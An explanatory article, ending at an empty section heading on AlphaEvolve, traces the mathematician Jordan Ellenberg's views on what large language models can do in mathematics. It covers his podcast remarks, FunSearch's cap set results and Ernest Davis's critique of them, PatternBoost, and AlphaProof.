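# Jordan Ellenberg on what large language models can and cannot do in mathematics

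## Who Ellenberg is, and what he said about machines and mathematics before FunSearch (2021 to 2023)

Jordan Ellenberg is an American mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also writes about mathematics for the general public. He works in number theory and algebraic geometry, fields that study whole-number solutions of equations, partly through the shapes those equations define. The child of two statisticians, he won two gold medals and a silver at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, according to the guest note for The Decision Lab's 2021 podcast *AlphaGO, Two Triangles, and your Political Intuitions Walk into a Bar*. After college at Harvard he took a one-year degree in fiction writing and wrote a novel, then returned to Harvard for a doctorate under the number theorist Barry Mazur, he told Quanta Magazine in *A Number Theorist Who Connects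 Math to Other Creative Pursuits* (2021). His 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong* was a bestseller, and his 2021 book about geometry, *Shape*, covers pandemics, gerrymandering and how computers learn to play games. He is also a co-author of the December 2023 paper on FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found new cap sets, objects about which he had earlier proved a theorem.

### Examples, conjectures, proofs and language models

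Mathematical research involves several tasks, and a machine can be good at one and hopeless at another. One is finding examples, which are specific objects with a wanted property. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 are an example for the equation x² + y² = z², since 9 + 16 = 25. Another is making conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved. Pierre de Fermat wrote in the seventeenth century that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A third task is proving such statements. Fermat's required an argument that covers infinitely many cases at once, and nobody had one until Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed a proof in the 1990s.

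A single example can also disprove a conjecture. Leonhard Euler guessed in the eighteenth century that nobody could make a fifth power by adding fewer than five positive fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can confirm it. Proofs are harder to find and check, because there are enormously many possible arguments and a wrong one can look right for years.

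A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to be a helpful assistant. When Ellenberg began to talk about AI in 2021, the best-known LLM was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced LLMs to the general public, came out in November 2022.

### The Fields Medal question

On episode *#190* of the Lex Fridman Podcast (June 2021), Fridman asked Ellenberg whether an AI system would one day win a Fields Medal, the prize that the International Mathematical Union gives every four years to mathematicians under forty. Ellenberg answered only "No," then joked that denying the possibility was his captcha, his proof of being human.

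Ellenberg said he was tremendously interested in what AI could do in pure mathematics. In 1890, he said, someone could earn a doctorate by computing the invariants of a polynomial ring under a finite group. Invariants are the polynomials that stay the same when one shuffles the variables in a prescribed way. If the shuffle swaps x and y, then x + y and xy are invariants, and every other invariant can be built from those two (x² + y², for instance, is (x + y)² − 2xy). For a complicated group, the calculation might take a year. Today a mathematician can get the answer by typing a few lines into a computer algebra program such as Magma or Sage, and so, Ellenberg said, "we don't think of that as math anymore even though it's the same thing."

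He never explained how this history supports the "No". He most likely meant that once a machine does a task reliably, mathematicians reclassify it as computation, and nobody gives prizes for computation. If so, his answer is as much about how people assign credit as about what machines can do. No advance in AI would refute it on its own, so the prediction is safer and less informative than it sounds.

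In 2021 Ellenberg said that attempts to get AI to prove interesting theorems had "not done so well". But he had just seen a paper in which a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers as it learns, had found counterexamples to conjectures. The conjectures were not famous, and the counterexamples looked to him like things a person might try after some work, but he still called it "pretty awesome". So he already rated machines higher at finding examples than at proving theorems, though he did not state this as a general rule.

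He then told a story from *Shape* that complicates any ranking of problems from easy to hard. The Conway knot is a closed loop in space, and for decades nobody could tell whether it is "slice", which roughly means that the loop forms the edge of a smooth disk in four dimensions. The world's best had failed at the problem for 20 years when Lisa Piccirillo proved that the knot is not slice. Her solution was simple and took only nine pages, two of them pictures. Ellenberg wondered whether mathematics needs a separate category for problems whose difficulty lies in finding out that they are not difficult.

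### Text as a random walk

His fullest account of text-producing machines from this period is *A Random Walk through the English Language*, a Scientific American article on a theme of the book. It opens with a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, invented in 1948. The player copies two letters from a random spot in a book, say I and N, then looks for IN in another book and writes down the character that follows it. The player then searches a third book for the latest two characters, and so on. Shannon's example begins "IN NO IST LAT WHEY", which isn't English but looks like it.

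The game is a Markov chain, a random process in which the odds for the next step depend only on the present state. Andrei Markov, a Russian mathematician and furious atheist, devised such chains to refute Pavel Nekrasov, who thought he had a mathematical proof of free will. Markov's chains were purely mechanical, yet they had the features that Nekrasov thought guaranteed freedom. Later Markov went through Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* by hand, sorting its letters into vowels and consonants. A vowel followed a vowel 12.8 percent of the time, and followed a consonant 66.3 percent of the time. In the fake Pushkin that a chain with these odds produces, the long-run share of vowels, v, must equal 0.128v + 0.663(1 − v), so v is about 43 percent. Markov found that he could tell this output from that of chains built on other Russian writers, so the percentages reflect something of an author's style.

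Ellenberg describes GPT-3 as learning "a gigantic Markov chain" for choosing the next word based on the previous 500 words, whereas Shannon had chosen the next letter based on the previous two.

This is a fair description of how the text is produced, one step at a time according to probabilities, but it passes quickly over the hard part, which is finding those probabilities. Shannon could look up his two letters in a book. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10²³⁴⁹ possible sequences of 500 words, and people have written practically none of them, so counting in libraries can't supply the probabilities. The network has to estimate sensible probabilities for passages nobody has written, and whatever an LLM can do in mathematics depends on how it does that. Ellenberg wrote only that one needs a rule giving the probabilities. His article is about where the idea came from, and he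 did not use it to set a limit on what such a rule might achieve.

Even so, Markov chains trained on American baby names from different years produce imitations that sound like their period, such as "Jalee" and "Rayerson" from the names of 2017 and "Vensie" from those of 1917. Ellenberg wrote that "one almost experiences it as creative."

### Surprise, difficulty and contested goals

The "almost" in that sentence came up again in the Decision Lab podcast. Its host, Brooke Struck, brought up AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that astonished professionals. Struck took their surprise as a sign that the program had gone beyond imitation. Ellenberg replied that people's surprise did not show that the move was new in any deeper sense. He said it might be an interpolation, a point inside the cloud of existing human moves that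 people had not noticed. He described this with a term from geometry, the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of a given set of points.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, is a good objection to the suggestion as it applies to Go. It learned only from the rules and from games against itself, so it had no human moves to average, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Still, an observer's astonishment is poor evidence about how a machine arrived at something, including when a program produces a mathematical object that startles the experts. Ellenberg had reason to care about the matter. In the Quanta Magazine interview, he said that the notion of a tension between mathematics and the creative world gets every mathematician's goat.

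The exchange rested on a distinction Ellenberg explained at some length to The Decision Lab, between "reverse engineering" and "curve fitting". Reverse engineering builds in knowledge of a problem's structure. Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the champion checkers program Chinook, knew a great deal about checkers. Curve fitting collects past results and interpolates statistically. Ellenberg put modern Go programs in this second category, along with language tools that predict the next word without being told what a noun is. He did not think reverse engineering could always win with more effort. Discussing programs that read handwritten digits, he told Fridman that mathematicians understand rotational symmetry perfectly, and that a program could easily spot a rotated copy of one fixed numeral. But he said people do something different when they tell a 2 from a 3, and he would be "shocked" if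 any classical notion of symmetry captured it.

Ellenberg lists among the questions of *Shape* why computers learn chess so much more easily than they learn to read a sentence. His remarks on the podcast suggest how he approached it. He said that tasks are difficult in different ways for different kinds of thinkers, so whenever somebody calls a problem difficult, one has to ask, "Difficult for whom?" People who picture difficulty as a single line from easy to hard see a machine master Go and conclude that it has passed them. Over the next few years, the first versions of ChatGPT supported his point about difficulty but weakened the chess example, because they wrote fluent sentences and made illegal chess moves.

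Ellenberg also thought games differ from most of life because everyone agrees on what winning means. In redistricting, the drawing of electoral boundaries, people dispute the goal. He described how researchers have a computer generate some 20,000 maps of a state without regard to party, then see where the legislature's actual map falls among them. In Wisconsin, he said, Republicans get some advantage simply from where people live, and the actual map doubles it. He was happy for a computer to produce this evidence but did not want it to draw the districts, because voters and courts would not accept that and, he had come to think, would be right not to. He suspected that people more often mistake a problem with a disputed goal for a game like checkers than the reverse.

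He did not place mathematics on this scale, and it is hard to place. Deciding whether a proof is valid is much like deciding who won at checkers, but deciding which theorems deserve a proof is not. Ellenberg noted that people still compete for the world championship in checkers even though the game has been solved, and it is a theorem that two perfect players will always draw. He said one could call this a waste of time, but his first guess would be that the players have some worthwhile reason.

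### After ChatGPT

By 2023 mathematicians were holding workshops on machines and mathematics. During a break in one of them, Ellenberg talked to a reporter for the New York Times article *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (2023), which the University of Wisconsin–Madison excerpted. He said that people like to attach gadgets to themselves that make it a little easier to get things right, and that AI might be such a gadget for mathematics. He thought it very clear that the question was "What can machines do for us, not what will machines do to us."

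That June he gave the closing remarks at a three-day meeting he had helped plan. The summary of them in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) is mostly paraphrase, but it is the most complete statement of his expectations from before FunSearch. He pointed to talks on programs that learn by trial and error to find counterexamples, and on formal languages that let a computer process mathematical reasoning. He said AI might also help form conjectures. It offered "rapid and eccentric exploration", and he valued the eccentricity because a machine that searches differently from a person will find things a person would not.

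He did not ask mathematicians to wait until they understood such machines. Another speaker, Rebecca Willett, had compared investing in machine learning without its mathematical foundations to investing in healthcare without understanding biology. Ellenberg also found the comparison apt, but because societies do invest in healthcare without understanding biology, and treatments and biology help each other advance. He still wanted the understanding to come eventually. On the podcast in 2021, he had imagined that fixing a malfunctioning neural network would one day resemble clinical psychology more than debugging, since nobody can point to a single bad neuron. Now he proposed mathematics as a testing ground for research into how these systems work inside, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as an insight.

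His forecast repeated the argument from 1890 under the name "historical incrementalism." He thought the future would most likely resemble the past, in which machines turned one task after another into computation and freed people to explore further. The present was new, he said, "in a way that rhymes with the past." The history he cited is real, but people could move on each time because there was further mathematics that the machines of the day could not do, and we cannot infer from history that there always will be.

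Ellenberg saw a role for people in mathematics even if machines became powerful. He observed that everyone says "artificial intelligence" and nobody says "artificial understanding". In his view, mathematicians do mathematics mainly to enlarge and deepen human understanding, and even putting proofs into a form that a computer can check serves that end and does not replace informal thought. He hoped that AI would go from assisting mathematics to collaborating with it.

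## FunSearch and the cap set problem (2023)

Ellenberg spent part of 2023 working with a team at Google DeepMind, according to his abstract for a lecture at the University of Southern California. The team's paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, appeared in Nature in December 2023. It introduced FunSearch, in which an LLM writes short programs and an ordinary program scores them. The team tried it mainly on the cap set problem.

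### Small cases and the product rule

A cap set is a set of vectors in which no three distinct members add up to zero modulo 3. The vectors here are lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, and n is the dimension. Three vectors add up to zero modulo 3 if their entries in every position add up to a multiple of 3, which happens exactly when the three entries are all equal or all different. Players of the card game Set look for the same pattern, and the game's 81 cards correspond to the 81 vectors of dimension 4.

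In dimension 1 the only vectors are 0, 1 and 2, which together form a forbidden triple, so the largest cap set has two members. In dimension 2 the largest has four, for instance (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Vectors made up of only 0s and 1s never have three different entries in the same position, so in any dimension n, all 2ⁿ of them form a cap set. Larger cap sets are possible in dimension 3, where the maximum is 9 rather than 8, and in dimension 4, where it is 20 rather than 16. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6.

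| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 2,187 | 6,561 |
| Largest cap set known before FunSearch | 2 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |

Let f(n) be the largest possible size of a cap set in dimension n. Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, gives a short proof that f(m+n) ≥ f(m)f(n). The proof takes a cap set A in dimension m and a cap set B in dimension n, and joins every vector in A to every vector in B. If three joined vectors add up to zero, so do their A parts and their B parts. Since A and B are cap sets, the three A parts must be identical, and so must the three B parts, which makes the three joined vectors identical.

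A single example thus gives a bound in every high dimension. Gluing the 20-member set to itself produces 400 vectors in dimension 8 and 8,000 in dimension 12, multiplying by 20 every four dimensions. The growth per dimension is the fourth root of 20, about 2.11, which is the example in Ellenberg's 2024 lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Pure Mathematics*. The 112-member set in dimension 6 gives a higher rate, about 2.195. Mathematicians want to know the true growth rate, the number c for which f(n) behaves roughly like cⁿ. The vectors made of 0s and 1s show that c is at least 2, and it can't exceed 3 because there are only 3ⁿ vectors.

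### The upper bound

For decades nobody could show that c was less than 3, and experts disagreed about whether it was. Ellenberg and Gijswijt (2016) settled the question in *On large subsets of $F_q^n$ with no three-term arithmetic progression* by proving that c is at most 2.756. They had independently found essentially the same argument by extending a new method of Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach, and they published it together.

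The proof turns a question about sets into one about polynomials. Suppose A is a cap set and P is a polynomial that is zero everywhere except possibly at the negatives of members of A. If a and b are different members of A, then a + b can't be the negative of a third, so P(a + b) = 0. The values P(a + b) therefore form a square table, with a row and a column for each member of A, in which every entry off the diagonal is zero. If P has low degree, the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few of them, and a diagonal table of low rank has few non-zero entries. If A were very large, one could choose a low-degree P that gives more non-zero entries than the rank allows.

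The size of A is therefore at most about three times the number of ways to choose n exponents, each 0, 1 or 2, with a total of at most 2n/3. A typical total is n, so such choices are exponentially rare, and their number grows roughly as 2.756^n. The argument applies to every cap set without requiring anyone to write it down.

### How FunSearch works

Mathematicians improve the lower bound by finding examples, but searching through all sets is hopeless. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space in dimension 8 at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰. Another co-author, Omar Fawzi, wrote in his 2026 lecture slides *FunSearch* that asking an LLM directly for the answer does not work and that the team did not trust it. FunSearch instead gives the LLM one small job inside a larger program.

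People first write the larger program, or skeleton. For cap sets, the skeleton goes through the vectors from the highest priority score to the lowest and adds each one to the set unless that would complete a forbidden triple. The LLM writes only the function that assigns the scores. The first version of this function gives all vectors the same score. If the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, the result is the set of all vectors containing only 0s and 1s, which has 256 members in dimension 8.

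FunSearch then takes two scoring functions from a pool of earlier attempts, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds a heading for version 2, which the LLM then writes. In his slides, Ellenberg summarized the request as "more like these". The team used Codey, a Google model trained on computer code, and did not train it further on the problem.

The evaluator then runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards the function if it crashes, takes more than 30 seconds or uses too much memory. Otherwise the function joins the pool, scored by the number of vectors in the cap set it produces. FunSearch is more likely to pick high-scoring and short functions for the next pair. It also divides the pool into ten "islands" that develop separately. Every four hours it empties the five worst islands and restarts each from a good function on a surviving island, so that one mediocre idea can't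 dominate the search.

The cycle then repeats, about a million times for the results in the paper. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400 for one of the larger searches, which needed two million programs.

### The new cap set and the new growth bound

In dimension 8, FunSearch produced a cap set with 512 members, beating the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. In dimensions 1 to 7, it matched the best known sizes.

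The 512-member set did not improve the bound on growth. The eighth root of 512 is about 2.181, less than the 2.195 that already follows from the 112-member set in dimension 6. Gluing two cap sets together never gives a better bound than the better of the two, so since the 1990s mathematicians have combined many such products. They use an admissible set, which is a list of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which each symbol stands for one of three small cap sets. For each string, they glue together the corresponding cap sets, and they put all the resulting vectors into one set. Conditions on the strings ensure that no forbidden triple appears. Tyrrell had used this method to reach a bound of 2.2180.

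The team had FunSearch look for admissible sets instead of cap sets. It found a complete set of 792 recipes of length 12, which raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the scoring function, they noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They checked the recipes and found that rotating the symbols within any group left the set unchanged. They then rewrote the skeleton to search only for sets with this symmetry. There are far fewer of those, so FunSearch could handle longer recipes. It found a set of 237,984 recipes of length 24, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

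Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years. It is, but it closed only about 0.4 percent of the gap to the upper bound of 2.756, and they acknowledge that a large gap remains. Others have since improved the lower bound. *X-evolve* (2025), which also uses an LLM to evolve programs, reached 2.2203, and Eric Naslund announced 2.22175. In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) used a recursive construction to prove 2.2292, a larger improvement than FunSearch's. The record of 512 in dimension 8 still stands.

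### What Ellenberg valued in it

DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch* (2023), by Alhussein Fawzi and Romera Paredes, presented the work as the first discovery made with an LLM on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics. In it, Ellenberg called the solutions "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers" and added, "When I study them, I learn something."

He made the same point to Nature, whose news report Scientific American reprinted as *AI Beats Humans on Unsolved Math Problem*. He said people can look at the successful programs and learn from them, whereas in other applications the AI is a black box. He was most excited about "modelling new modes of human–machine collaboration", and wanted to use such systems "as a force multiplier" rather than a replacement for human mathematicians. That June he had hoped that AI would go from assisting mathematics to collaborating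 with it, and FunSearch gave him an example.

The symmetry supports his point well, because people discovered it by reading a program and then used it to get a better result. A list of the 792 recipes would have contained the same regularity, but the code made it easier to see. The code still took work to read. The researchers ran FunSearch again on the first successful function, adding a small penalty for high-scoring recipes that the skeleton had to reject, because they expected this to make the code clearer. It did, but it also made the function longer.

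People learned more about the 512-member set by studying the vectors and the code together. The team first noticed that the 128 vectors at the top of the list contained no zeros. The code compared entries in mirror-image positions, which suggested how to describe the rest, and the researchers worked out a short recipe by hand. They saw that the construction resembled Raymond Hill's classical 112-member set in dimension 6. Holden (2026) made the connection exact in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*. A general rule turns a suitable cap set with s members, c of which stay fixed under a certain change of signs, into one with 4(s + c) members in two more dimensions. Hill's set has s = 112 and c = 16, which gives 512. Holden applied the rule to the 236-member set in dimension 7 and got a set of 1,104 vectors in dimension 9, a new record, which contains two copies of the FunSearch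 set.

In 2021 Ellenberg said that a startling Go move might only be an interpolation between known moves. Something similar may be true of this set. The LLM can't have copied it, because nobody had found it before, but it turned out to be closely related to an object from the 1970s.

### Why the LLM's mistakes did no harm

LLMs often state false things with confidence, and in mathematics a single false step can ruin a proof. In his slides, Ellenberg wrote that FunSearch has no such problem "because assessment doesn't involve the LLM!" The LLM's mistakes only waste some computing time. If it writes nonsense, the program fails to run and the evaluator discards it. If it writes a working function based on a bad idea, the skeleton still excludes every vector that would complete a forbidden triple, so the result is a valid but small cap set.

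Anyone can also check the final answer without trusting Google. Any two vectors determine the third that would complete a forbidden triple, so an ordinary computer can go through all 130,816 pairs in the 512-member set and confirm almost at once that the third vector is always absent.

The check proves that f(8) is at least 512, but not that a set of 513 is impossible. "We don't prove that we cannot improve over that," the DeepMind researcher Alhussein Fawzi said in the Scientific American reprint. Ruling out 513 would require an argument that covers every set of that size, as the Ellenberg–Gijswijt theorem does for much larger sets, and FunSearch does not produce arguments. Its failure to find a larger set is weak evidence that none exists, since 136 of the 140 runs also failed to find a set of 512.

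The same design limits what FunSearch can be used for. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that it works best when a fast evaluator can measure how much better one attempt is than another, and when people can supply a program skeleton with one part left open. They say theorem proving is outside its scope. A cap set of 480 points is clearly better than one of 450, but it is unclear how to score a proof that doesn't yet work.

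### Ernest Davis's objections

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the excitement unwarranted. In a review titled *Using a large language model to generate program mutations for a genetic algorithm* (2024), he argued that the LLM merely supplies random-looking variations for genetic programming, a much older technique that changes programs slightly, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. In his account, nobody tells the LLM what the problem is or what the rest of the program does, so even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could not use it there. He found FunSearch "remarkable for the shallowness of the mathematical understanding that it seems to exhibit".

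The team largely agreed with him on that point. They wrote in their paper that the LLM probably "does not use much context about the problem" and is best seen as a source of varied programs with an occasional interesting idea. Davis went a little too far in saying that the LLM is never told anything. The functions in the prompt come with a written description, and in a related problem about graphs this hints at the task, though it hardly explains it, by mentioning the "independent set" that the program is meant to build.

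Ellenberg's observations also fit Davis's view. A cap set remains a cap set after any invertible linear change of coordinates, but FunSearch did not seem to find this symmetry, only the much simpler one of reordering the positions. It did not seem to find the product rule either. But Ellenberg reported that starting the search from functions he had chosen carefully "did not improve performance!", so expert knowledge was not an obvious remedy.

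The team tested whether the LLM mattered by replacing it with random changes to the code in the search for a complete symmetric set of 3,003 recipes. After more than 50 million programs, every run without the LLM was stuck at least 240 recipes short. With Codey, two runs in five found the complete set within 2.5 million programs. According to more detailed figures that Davis obtained from the team, the best Codey run began 1,161 recipes short and was 468 short after 840 calls to the LLM, while the random version needed over a million programs to get within 800. So the LLM contributed a great deal, most likely because it had learned what sensible code looks like. That is more than the word "mutation" suggests, though it isn't mathematical understanding.

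The other parts mattered as well. In the supplement's tests, no run found the complete set without the skeleton, or when the LLM was asked for new functions without being shown the best earlier ones, and the average results were much worse in both cases. With a single island, none of five runs succeeded. With one earlier function in the prompt instead of two, one run succeeded instead of two, but five runs are too few to make much of that difference. StarCoder, a freely available LLM, never found the complete set either, but it still beat the growth bound that had stood before FunSearch. Credit therefore belongs to the whole system and the people who built it, and headlines about an LLM solving a mathematical problem gave the LLM too much of it.

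Davis did admire the exchange over the symmetry, which he thought was the most interesting part of the project, and he gave Ellenberg 99.99 percent of the credit for it. The paper says only that "we" noticed the symmetry, so it does not establish that Ellenberg was the one who saw it. Davis also asked, reasonably, which other problems the team had tried without success, since the paper does not say. On why the method worked on the four problems reported, he wrote, "God only knows, and I doubt that God much cares." Alhussein Fawzi told MIT Technology Review that the team had hypotheses but did not know exactly why it worked, a remark Al-Sibai repeated for Futurism.

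Davis predicted that FunSearch would prove one of the most niche and least promising ways of applying AI to mathematics. He was right that it suits only certain problems, but there turned out to be many of them. Ellenberg and other colleagues later wrote a version for working mathematicians, and Google DeepMind developed the method into AlphaEvolve, which, according to Omar Fawzi, had helped with hundreds of mathematical problems by 2026.

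## From FunSearch to AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve (2024 to January 2026)

In July 2024 Ellenberg spoke about FunSearch at ANTS XVI, the sixteenth Algorithmic Number Theory Symposium. His title included the phrase "experiments and speculations", and his slides include a scale for judging the experiments. The lowest level is a program that produces a good example of one particular size, as FunSearch did with its cap set in dimension 8. The next level is a program that gives a human reader a good idea for every size, and the one after that is a program that handles every size by itself. Ellenberg continued the list with jokes about annihilating humanity and making research mathematics obsolete.

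Ellenberg speculated mostly about who would use FunSearch, and for what. "DeepMind wants to work on hard problems; I want to work on easy problems," he wrote. He probably meant that a famous problem makes a good demonstration, while most mathematicians work on questions that few people have tried, where even a decent example can help. He asked whether FunSearch could become a tool for these mathematicians, and whether it could work outside combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements such as sets and networks.

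He also described an attempt to teach a neural network the Möbius function. This function gives 0 for any whole number divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 12. For any other number, it gives 1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The network did much better than chance, but it was only answering 0 for multiples of 4 and guessing between 1 and −1 for everything else. This strategy involves no counting of prime factors and is right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for always answering 0.

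Ellenberg then imagined a network that, given more data, also learned to spot multiples of 9, then of 25, and so on. A network that checked only the squares of 2, 3, 5 and 7 could tell whether a square divides a number about 98 percent of the time, though it would cover only four of the infinitely many primes. Accuracy would approach 100 percent, he wrote, while the "proportion of concept learned is 0%." He left open whether such a machine has learned the concept, but a high score is weak evidence that it has.

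In 2021 Ellenberg had not said whether mathematics is more like a game or more like redistricting, where people dispute the goal. In the abstract of a public lecture from around the time of the ANTS talk, which the research institute SLMath published, he put mathematics in between, since it has well-defined rules, as chess does, but people judge success in it by ingenuity and importance, as they do in poetry. He asked whether machines can prove theorems and whether they can have mathematical ideas, and raised much the same questions in a March 2025 lecture at the University of Hawai’i at Mānoa.

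### PatternBoost

The next tool he helped to build, *PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024), trains a small transformer from scratch on mathematical examples alone, instead of using a ready-made LLM. A transformer is the type of neural network inside LLMs. FunSearch evolves programs that build examples, while PatternBoost works on the examples themselves. An ordinary search program first improves each example by small changes. The transformer then learns from the best results and generates similar ones, which become the starting points for another round of small changes. Ellenberg and his colleagues compare this to bicycle design, in which each maker tinkers with a model until it rides well, and then somebody who has seen many good bicycles designs a new one.

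Their practice problem was to find the most connections a network of 20 points can have if no three points are all connected to each other. The answer is 100, which is reached by dividing the points into two groups of ten and connecting every point to all the points in the other group. The team first made 40,000 networks by adding connections at random until no more would fit. Most had about 66 connections, and the best two had 99. After training on the top quarter, the transformer generated 100,000 new candidates. Only 37,000 were the right length to describe a network, but after the search program tidied those up, 46 had the full 100 connections. Five rounds later, almost all the networks the transformer produced were split into two groups, although the team had not given it that structure.

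PatternBoost also disproved a 30-year-old conjecture about cubes. A six-dimensional cube has 64 corners and 192 edges, and one can walk from any corner to any other in at most six steps. The problem is to remove as many edges as possible while keeping this true. A standard construction keeps 82 edges, and mathematicians had conjectured that nobody could do better. PatternBoost found a way to keep only 81. A single example was enough to disprove the conjecture, as with Lander and Parkin's fifth powers, but it does not establish the minimum in higher dimensions.

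The method did much worse after a small change to the practice problem. When loops of four connections are forbidden instead of triangles, a network of 33 points can have up to 96 connections. Fifty million random attempts reached 89, and the basic version of PatternBoost reached 91. The team reached 96 only with a larger transformer and 116.5 million searches. With 40 points, they reached only 117, while the known maximum is 127. Part of the improvement came from adding a comma after each row of the table that describes a network, which cut the share of unusable outputs from about a third to between 5 and 10 percent. Charton and colleagues write that with such choices "one tries everything, or everything one has time to try."

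### A public version of FunSearch

In March 2025, Ellenberg and colleagues released a version of FunSearch that anyone can run, described in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*. It was closer to the tool for working mathematicians that Ellenberg had wanted. The user edits a short piece of Python code that defines the problem and the score, then picks an LLM from one of many companies. A short run in the team's tests cost between 50 cents and 20 dollars. Ernest Davis (2025) reports in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that Ellenberg told him "it took some serious work" to make FunSearch usable by mathematicians, and that Kit Fraser-Taliente did most of it.

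The team tested it on three problems and set no record on any of them.

| Problem | Best known | Best in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set in dimension 8 | 512 | 448 |
| Points in a 64 × 64 grid, no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 96 |
| Admissible set of whole numbers from 0 to 5,000 | 672 | 582 |

A set of whole numbers is admissible if, for every prime, its members miss at least one possible remainder after division by that prime. The numbers 0, 2 and 4 are not admissible because they leave all three possible remainders after division by 3, so adding the same number to each always produces a multiple of 3. Number theorists use tightly packed admissible sets to prove that primes keep occurring close together. The cap set result is also surprising because newer LLMs may well have had the 512-member program in their training data.

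Spending more did not reliably help. GPT-4o, the most expensive LLM in the tests, had the best average on the isosceles problem and one of the worst on admissible sets. With one of Google's models, eight short runs costing $4 altogether did at least as well on every problem as a single $25 run.

Changes that look trivial to a mathematician had large effects on FunSearch's results. An isosceles-free set can be built by adding points to an empty grid or by removing them from a full one, but when FunSearch had to decide which points to remove, its functions did worse than random choice. Results also got worse when the function could see which points were already on the grid, even though a chess program that ranked all its moves before the game, without seeing the position, would play terribly. FunSearch often writes a correct test for prime numbers at the first attempt, but it has much more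 trouble writing one for numbers that are five less than a prime.

The authors did learn something about isosceles triangles from the successful functions, which nearly always favored points near the edge of the grid. Three points form an isosceles triangle when a certain expression in the differences between their coordinates equals zero, which is less likely when the differences are large. The authors say this is obvious once observed, but it had not occurred to them before. This is the middle level on the scale from the ANTS talk, where a program gives a person an idea for every size.

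### "No intuition yet"

After these experiments, Ellenberg told the New York Times that "we have no intuition yet" about which problems will be hard for AI and which will be easy. "We need to learn that," he added in *Can A.I. quicken the pace of math discovery?* (2025), which the University of Wisconsin–Madison excerpted. He had made a related point in 2021, when he said that whenever somebody calls a problem difficult, one has to ask for whom. His own results support his view, since FunSearch had far more trouble recognizing numbers that are five less than a prime than recognizing primes, although the task is formally no more complex.

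The article was about Exponentiating Mathematics, a program of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. DARPA describes the goal on its *expMath* page as an AI co-author that can propose and prove useful abstractions. The teams work on breaking long proofs into reusable steps and translating between ordinary mathematical writing and formal proofs. Ellenberg was on a team applying for a grant. His university is not among the 13 that DARPA lists, though that does not rule out a role on a team led from elsewhere.

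### AlphaProof and the Olympiad

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, searches for proofs instead of examples. It works in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A neural network suggests steps, and Lean checks them. In training, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of statements, and DeepMind used the proofs it found to improve the network. Lean serves the same purpose as the evaluator in FunSearch, except that it gives no score for a proof that is nearly right.

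People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of them. AlphaGeometry 2, another DeepMind system, solved a fourth, which brought the combined score to silver-medal level. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the field where Ellenberg and his colleagues had done best at finding examples.

Ellenberg does not seem to have commented publicly on AlphaProof. He came closest in 2025 on The TechEd Podcast's *Love It or Hate It*, when the host, Matt Kirchner, mentioned a newer DeepMind system that had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems. "I don't believe in benchmarks," Ellenberg said. He granted that they help an investor compare companies, but the only one that mattered to him was whether machines help produce material that is "substantively useful for mathematics". That had "not happened very much yet",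 he said, though he did not think it impossible.

He added that people could not get something of interest just by asking ChatGPT in English. "Maybe it'll work in the future. Doesn't work now." This was soon out of date. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT in October 2025 to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimization method. Asking was still not enough, because Ryu had to check every argument and throw out the wrong ones. But by May 2026 an internal OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Ellenberg had underestimated how well the Olympiad results foreshadowed this progress.

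On the podcast, he again predicted that, in the long term, mathematicians would reclassify whatever machines take over as computation. He had already said this about research in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the passage: "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation.'" He was more worried about writing, where he feared that people would lower their standards to match what an LLM produces, because it is convenient.

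### AlphaEvolve and a question about shuffled cards

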